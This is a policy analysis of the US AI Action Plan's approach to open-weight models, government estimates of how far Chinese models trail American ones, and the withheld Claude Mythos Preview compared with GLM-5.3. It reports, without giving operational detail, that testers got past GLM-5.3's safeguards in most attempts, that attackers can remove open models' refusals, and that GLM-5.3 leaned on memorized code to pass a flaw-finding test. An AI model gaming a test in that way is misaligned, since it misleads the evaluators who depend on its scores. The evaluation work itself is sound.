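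Lambert warned, however, that spreading computing power across all of academia leaves too little in any one place to train a leading model. Suppose NAIRR had 6,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would take all 6,000 chips six months. If NAIRR divided the chips equally among 600 teams, each team would have ten chips and would need about 300 years.

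The last recommendation gave a new job to NTIA, which had consulted the public on open models under Biden, as Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* pointed out. Lambert had not expected the measure but welcomed it, because American companies publish few open models mainly for lack of business value, and more customers might change that. It is unclear whether NTIA has held any such meetings, and the Wilson Center's discussion of the Plan's results does not mention them. Of the Plan's 103 recommendations, the Center counted seven as having produced a completed public output, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

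The government could have created demand more directly by buying open models. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) reported that the Plan does not encourage federal agencies to use them. Mozilla president Mark Surman had suggested in 2023 that procurement could support open technology, which was struggling to find a market. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies replied that closed software is often the right choice, so the Plan was the wrong place for a strict rule.

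American open models have appeared since the Plan, but its role in them is doubtful. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the Plan came out, but it had already announced an open model in March. Reflection's Beam and Amazon's Ergo followed in November and December 2026, and nothing links either to the Plan's five measures. Ergo still trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro sixteen months after the White House called for leading American open models.

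### Watching Chinese models

The two paragraphs on open models do not name China. Elsewhere, however, the drafters gave agencies several tasks that concern Chinese AI:

- CAISI is to check leading Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and publish the results where appropriate.
- CAISI and national security agencies are to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. They are also to assess how capable these systems are and how many people use them.
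- The intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices are to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects that could affect national security.

CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* connected the censorship tests with the growing popularity of Chinese models. CAISI ran such a test in September 2025 and found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models in the comparison. This result is useful to a school or news service choosing a model, but it does not help in deciding whether to restrict an American one, because a model's answers about Taiwan do not show how well it can hack.

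Capability assessments are more useful for that decision. They led to CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and to its estimates of the Chinese lag. The Wilson Center took these as evidence of a working evaluation program but found no public record of how agencies use the results in purchasing or other decisions.

The time gained by a restriction depends on when the next Chinese model will come out. Officials could learn this from intelligence but not from tests, which only show what a model can do once it is available. If officials learn in March that a Chinese laboratory plans to publish a strong model in July, they know that withholding a similar American model in April would gain about three months. Outsiders are unlikely to see such estimates, so they can't check them.

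Lambert read the Plan's approach as a sign that the administration would not soon try to ban Qwen or DeepSeek. He was uneasy about government tests of a model's values, which he expected to become part of the American argument over "woke AI". He wanted American models to win by being more useful.

### Security tests and export controls

In its third pillar, the AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to work with developers to test leading models for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives capabilities. According to the plan, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" soon.

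This resembles NTIA's policymaking runway, but it depends on how far foreign models trail American ones instead of how far open models trail closed ones. If CAISI finds a dangerous hacking skill in a closed American model in January, and Chinese laboratories need eight months to match it, the government has until September to prepare. But if another American company publishes the weights of an equally skilled model in March, adversaries can download it then. The AI Action Plan does not discuss this case, although its first pillar encourages American companies to publish.

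The AI Action Plan also does not specify what should happen after a worrying test result. CAISI can report that a model helps people attack power stations, but nothing in the Plan would then limit the developer's freedom to release the weights.

The plan's export controls all concern hardware. It calls for chips that can verify their own location, more checks on who uses exported chips, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. If allies sell China what the United States will not, Washington could respond with tariffs or by claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology.

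But enforcement was weak. Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced AI processors had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls. According to the Wilson Center, by August 2026 the administration had not yet made major changes to the chip controls it inherited from Biden.

### Screening DNA orders

The biosecurity section proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA, a safeguard that does not depend on anyone withholding a model. Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and reports the order if it cannot resolve it.

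Suppliers screen the materials a customer orders, so it doesn't matter where the customer learned what to order. If three people ordered the same dangerous sequence, one after using Kimi K3, another after using Beam, and the third after reading textbooks, a careful supplier would flag all three orders. Withholding Beam would have affected only one of these people, who could have used Kimi K3 instead.

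AI can still weaken screening if it helps someone design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the supplier's list. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current list-based screening as uneven across the industry and predicts that it will miss AI-generated agents over time.

The Plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary statements. It also asked OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had recommended the funding requirement, which its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces to Biden's revoked AI order and a biosecurity order that Trump signed in May 2025. In April 2024, the government had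 already tied research funding to the use of suppliers that follow screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Trump's May 2025 order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether it had done so. The White House finally issued a new policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main rules:

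- Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified. They must also keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized.
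- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is much stricter than the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers' own statements, but it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money. NTIA's main worry in 2024 was a non-expert working alone, who probably has no federal grant to lose. A supplier that serves universities may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

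Only Congress can readily close that gap, and members have introduced bills in both chambers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting mandatory screening in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too.

A US screening law would not stop foreign suppliers from selling unscreened DNA to customers outside the country, though Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that they may adopt American rules to keep selling in the United States. The size of the American market gives the US government some influence over these suppliers, but no comparable influence over a Chinese developer that gives its model weights away.

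### The Plan and the NTIA report compared

| | NTIA report, July 2024 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What are the risks and benefits of published weights, and should the government restrict them? | How can the United States have leading open models? |
| Evidence | Research, public comments and a long discussion of risks and benefits | Two paragraphs on benefits, with no sources cited |
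| Trigger for restriction | Marginal risks that substantially outweigh marginal benefits, with the thresholds left to others | None |
| Time a restriction would buy | No estimate, though NTIA expected open models to catch up "within months or years" | No estimate |

Both the Action Plan and NTIA's earlier report left developers free to publish model weights, so the immediate result for them was the same. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, had already praised NTIA for "embracing openness". Lambert thought NTIA's report was also positive about open models but had much less power than the plan to set the government's agenda.

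The larger difference is that NTIA wanted to allow restrictions based on test results, while the White House kept much of the testing but dropped that option.

The Plan did not set out when the government would impose controls on a model, and this soon became a practical problem, even for closed models. In June 2026, the government imposed controls on Anthropic's models after the company's partners reported ways around the safeguards. A month later, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had departed from the Plan and fueled market uncertainty.

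The Plan offers no evidence for several of its central claims: that open models become lasting standards, that releasing American weights spreads American values, and that its five measures would produce a leading model. It also doesn't address whether published weights help rival states or criminals, two questions that took up much of NTIA's report.

In July 2025, the Plan's drafters could have argued against restricting publication on the grounds that it would buy little time. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had already published strong models, so blocking an American model of similar ability would have achieved little. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published the following month, supported the same conclusion for biology. The Plan does not make this argument, which applies only to models that add little to what is already public. Using it would have required the drafters to consider an American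 model well ahead of every open rival. Under the Plan as written, the developer of such a model could publish it like any other.

### Did the Plan help China or neglect misuse?

Officials who thought openness helped China could cite a November 2024 Reuters report that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model to handle military information. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how heavily China was spending on its own AI. By mid-2025 this was a good argument for models like Llama, but it would not apply to the best American closed models.

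In the plan's third pillar, the White House also promised to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Publishing weights makes such free-riding easy. The White House could have argued that the gain in worldwide users outweighs what China would learn, but it never compared the two.

Supporters mostly repeated the argument about standards. The technology-policy analyst Daniel Castro told FedScoop that supporting open models would let the United States help shape global norms "rather than having those norms dictated by others", and warned that restrictions could hold back innovation. Clément Delangue presented openness as a key part of winning the AI race against China in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*. Delangue runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so his company gains when developers publish more of them.

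Samir Jain, vice president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the Plan "unbalanced" in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Jain counted its support for open models and testing among its strengths, but thought its attempts to block state AI laws and police the truthfulness of AI outweighed them.

Misuse got less attention in the first reactions to the plan than in NTIA's consultation. FedScoop covered critics' concerns about misuse and security in a single sentence. The dispute sharpened in 2026, when, by the Wilson Center's account, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei repeatedly argued that open models are inherently unsafe. Nvidia and other American companies formed an alliance to defend open models. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to those who run open ones.

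An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) gives the fullest reply to the misuse argument. It points out that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open models, many teams can look for weaknesses and build defenses.

These are good reasons not to treat closed models as safe. But the reply leaves out what happens after someone finds a dangerous weakness. A developer can fix a closed model for every user at once, while an attacker can keep using the old version of an open model.

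## How the government measures the Chinese lag

The AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to assess how capable adversaries' AI systems are. In its best-known assessment, on May 1, 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. Other estimates of the lag for Chinese or open models range from two to twelve months. The estimates differ mostly because the evaluators use different tests.

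### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that a computer can check. Its results for V4 and two closed American models were:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
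| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Two of these benchmarks are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, and only a few outside parties may have seen this set. Privacy matters because a developer can train a model on a public benchmark, either on purpose or because the web pages it collected contain the answers.

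CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had set the model up correctly. The hacking result is less reliable than the others because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated the 32% figure from those.

### From test results to one score

CAISI combines the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

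p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For the May estimate, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. The five domains get equal weight, as do the benchmarks within each domain.

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points. CAISI says that every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4's.

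That figure is slightly low because of rounding. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points. By that definition 200 points multiply the odds by 3.16, and 460 points multiply them by about 14. In terms of individual tasks:

| Difficulty of the task, in points | Chance that V4 solves it | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|---|
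| 400 | 91% | 99% |
| 800 | 50% | 93% |
| 1200 | 9% | 59% |

GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times V4's in every row, but the difference is hard to see on easy tasks. This is why the two models score almost the same on the three mathematics benchmarks. The ratio is also smaller on a whole benchmark than on a single task, partly because a benchmark contains many tasks that both models solve or both fail. On the hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5's overall odds were about five times V4's.

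Giving each model a single score also means assuming that models differ only in overall ability, not in what they are good at. V4 scored 199 points lower than Opus 4.6 overall but beat it on four of the nine benchmarks, mostly by a point or two.

### From a score to a number of months

To turn the score into a lag, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and looks for an earlier American model with the same score. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's frontier models, counting only those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The American line was roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

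GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4, so American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, or 58 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error in V4's score changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks, far less than CAISI's choice of benchmarks does.

American scores also rose unevenly, by about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and then by 261 in the two months to GPT-5.5. If DeepSeek had released V4 in February 2026, it would have been six months behind and about 200 points below Opus 4.6. By April it was eight months behind and 460 points below GPT-5.5, so the lag was a third longer but the difference in ability had more than doubled.

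### DeepSeek's two months

DeepSeek's own technical report made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only about two months behind.

The disagreement lies in three of the nine CAISI benchmarks above, where V4 scored 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6. These were the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek's report included none of them. On the other six, V4 was ahead of Opus 4.6 or no more than five points behind.

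DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material that resembles the public tests. V4 may also be worse at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, which many public tests do not contain. The hacking result favors the second explanation, because V4 did badly on that benchmark even though CAISI describes it as public.

CAISI's choice of tests is open to objection too. CAISI developed both PortBench and the hacking benchmark, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose job under the AI Action Plan includes promoting American AI abroad. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results.

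Choosing the mix in advance is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the mix is right. CAISI tested abstract reasoning with one benchmark and mathematics with three, yet each counts for a fifth of the overall score. An evaluator who cared mainly about science and mathematics could just as honestly have chosen a different mix in advance and found a much shorter lag.

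CAISI and Z.ai disagreed in a similar way two months later. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 60%.

The V4 evaluation compares V4's cost with that of only one American model, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison omits the cost of failed attempts. It left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. The comparison supports a claim that V4 was cheap for its ability on tasks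 that a small American model could also do.

### From eight months to six

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was behind the American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. By May 2026, DeepSeek had at least become competitive on cost.

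In December 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It reported scores for each domain but did not give the lag in months.

The next lag estimate comes from CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI found the model about equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The estimate two months before had been eight months, but CAISI had since changed its set of benchmarks, so the difference does not establish that the lag shrank. The 15 benchmarks used for the new estimate no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst, and CAISI had added ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks.

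GLM-5.2 scored hardly better than V4 on the benchmarks used for both models. It scored 42% on PortBench against V4's 44%, and 75% on SWE-Bench Verified against 74%. Its clearest gain was in hacking, where it scored 39% against V4's estimated 32%. So some of the apparent two-month improvement probably comes from the change of tests. CAISI would have to score both models on the same set of benchmarks to show how much.

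### How far behind in hacking?

Hacking is the only dangerous ability for which several evaluators have published estimates of the lag. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model independently. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test:

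- **Short tasks.** Models got five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, four months older. V4 matched Opus 4.5, five months older.
- **A simulated network.** Models had to carry out a 32-step attack on about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a little under seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

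V4 was therefore more than seven months behind in the network attack, so the upper end of UK AISI's range applies to GLM-5.2 but not to every recent open model. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. A model that stalls halfway may lack a particular hacking skill or be bad at sticking to a long plan.

Open models improved again with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly and published the results on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

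In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The average conceals the result that would matter most to an attacker. In one of its ten attempts, K3 completed the whole attack. If each attempt really had a 10% chance, someone willing to make 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. (Ten attempts are too few to know the true rate, and the network had no defenders and a deliberately planted way in.)

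The joint assessment gives no lag in months. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models.

Cheaper models make repeated attempts more practical. According to UK AISI, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 at advertised prices. An attacker could run V4 about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Tests that give every model the same number of tokens don't account for this advantage, although repeated attempts don't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step.

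In the most recent hacking estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the top open model on its hacking index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch explained in an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that it built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs attacks. In the same analysis, Epoch placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

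The jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026 is a reason not to read too much into the four-month lag measured for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out before those two models. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

### Why the estimates differ

For open models in general, Epoch AI estimated an overall lag of three months in October 2025. For the period from January to May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four. Here are the main estimates together:

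| Evaluator and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
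| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

CAISI and Epoch differ on whether the lag is longer in hacking or in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models in hacking than overall, while Epoch found that open models were further behind in hacking. They measured different models at different times and could both be right, so an official can't assume that dangerous abilities always arrive later than general ones.

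CAISI's eight-month estimate of the lag and Epoch's four-month estimate, both published in May 2026, may conflict less than they seem to. Epoch likened the size of its average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's gap spans the same two models, since V4 matched GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the leader. The two evaluators thus roughly agreed on how much better the closed models were, but differed on how many months of progress that represented, which depends on when each index shows closed models making their gains.

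News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it was around 3% by October.

A percentage like this shrinks as models approach a test's maximum score, even if one of them remains much better at harder work. On CAISI's five science and mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averaged 94% and V4 averaged 91%, so V4 was less than 4% behind. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 averaged 76% and V4 averaged 41%, so V4 was 46% behind.

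### What the lags can say about time bought

These lags are measured against American models, most of which are closed. An estimate of the time a restriction would buy has to use an open American model instead.

CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking happen to allow such a comparison, because they include gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in August 2025. Suppose the government had blocked it. Of the Chinese open models CAISI tested, DeepSeek R1-0528 was already out, and Kimi K2 Thinking followed three months later:

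| Benchmark | gpt-oss | R1-0528 (already out) | Kimi K2 Thinking (three months later) | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2% | 36.0% | 50.5% | Up to 3 months |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5% | 35.5% | 40.0% | Possibly more than 3 months |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6% | 44.6% | 56.2% | None |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2% | 81.3% | 83.8% | None |

DeepSeek V3.1, also in CAISI's comparison, scored below gpt-oss on both hacking benchmarks. Blocking gpt-oss would therefore have gained no time in science or software engineering but perhaps three months or more in hacking, a difference that an overall score would not have shown.

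The estimate is rough. CAISI tested models from only a few Chinese developers, so another developer may have caught up sooner. Moonshot may also have learned something from gpt-oss, in which case blocking its release would have bought more time than estimated.

The lags are also based on what models can do, which is not always what people can get them to do. CAISI tested leading American models for its July assessment with their external safeguards switched off. Ordinary users of those models face filters, so someone with criminal plans may not get the full capability until an open model reaches it. Evaluators left the open models' trained-in refusals in place, although an attacker can remove them. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A skilled attacker's wait may therefore be a little shorter than the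 measured lag.

Officials also need the results quickly. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. Its Kimi K2 Thinking assessment took 36 days. The lag may be only four months, so a one-month wait could use up a quarter of it. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), which puts the overall Chinese lag at three to twelve months, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that evaluators can sometimes finish before the weights are released if the developer offers the model as a service first.

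Past lags may also be a poor guide to the lag in 2027. In November 2026, new American limits on overseas data centers and stronger defenses against distillation were delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

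If Moonshot's next major release would match a withheld American model, and that model could have come out at any point in Moonshot's release cycle, the slowdown would raise the average wait for a match from three months to six. But the slowdown would have to affect every leading Chinese developer, because any one of them could publish a match.

### No published lag for biology

None of these CAISI or UK AISI assessments gives a lag for biological-weapons capability. The V4 evaluation contains no test of whether the model helps people make such weapons. Its two science benchmarks include biology questions. V4 scored 90% on one of them, GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but these scores measure only how well the models answer graduate-level exam questions. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

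DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6%, according to CNAS. To turn that score into a lag, an evaluator would need to know when a closed model first reached 38.6% on the same test.

CAISI already fits a separate statistical model for hacking, with its own scores and trend lines. It could do the same for biology by running one set of laboratory-knowledge tests on the leading open and closed models of the past two years, but this would only measure the lag in test scores. To measure the lag in uplift, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with novices, using successive open and closed models.

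## A withheld model and a comparable open release: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. It gave access only to selected organizations that build or maintain important software. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and by the end of September Anthropic had concluded that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building attacks. The case offers a rare chance to measure how much time withholding a leading model gained and what people did with that time.

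### Why Anthropic held the model back

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic was most worried about the second step. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. In the Linux kernel, for example, it linked several flaws so that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine. It also found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

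Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations in fields such as power, water and health care.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models similar to Claude Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months after that forecast.

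### Counting the days

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That schedule would put the weights' release around August 28, which is consistent with Blanco (2026), where *GLM-5.3* reports that they had been public for more than a month by October 6. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, and Anthropic followed on September 29.

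| End of the interval | Days since April 7 (first partners announced) | Days since June 2 (150 more organizations) |
|---|---|---|
| August 14: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 | 73 |
| About August 28: Z.ai publishes the weights | 143 | 87 |
| September 17: CAISI's assessment | 163 | 107 |
| September 29: Anthropic's assessment | 175 | 119 |

Attackers who rely on downloads could use GLM-5.3 as soon as its weights were released, so the best single figure for their wait is about 143 days, just under five months. The public learned how capable the model was from the two assessments, but attackers could already use it by then.

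Some of the first partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7, while the organizations that joined in June had less than three months with it before anyone could download GLM-5.3. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available, Anthropic expanded a program through which other security professionals can apply for its strongest models.

Anthropic kept its model private, so the date of the rival release is known here rather than guessed. The remaining uncertainty is what counts as comparable.

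Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 is also a closed model, so people who rely on downloadable models still had to wait for one with this capability.

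With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's one success is hard to distinguish from three. Going by this test alone, one could therefore end the interval after 111 days, on July 27, when K3's weights were released. But K3 had not produced a complete exploit, and Anthropic's concern had been exploits.

### How close was GLM-5.3?

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. This finding put it ahead of Kimi K3 but did not establish that it matched Mythos Preview.

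The evidence that GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview comes mainly from Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work. In their tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco. Chance could explain the difference. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

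Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and officials see a free Chinese model as dangerous. Z.ai also benefits when people think its model is nearly as good as Anthropic's, so the two companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The gap in exploits is larger in Z.ai's own scores than in Anthropic's. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm they are real, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. But Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April, so these scores do not measure the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

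ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash, so the 54.4% also doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 completed exploits for half of the flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), adds that each task's result combines everything the model achieved across three revisions.

Outside testers confirmed a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*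 (2026).

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some hacking scores. It had inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model relied on its memory of the code in about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined. Remembering the original code can help a model find a flaw added later, but not one that was there from the start. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorization may inflate all the models' scores without explaining why GLM-5.3 did so well against its rivals.

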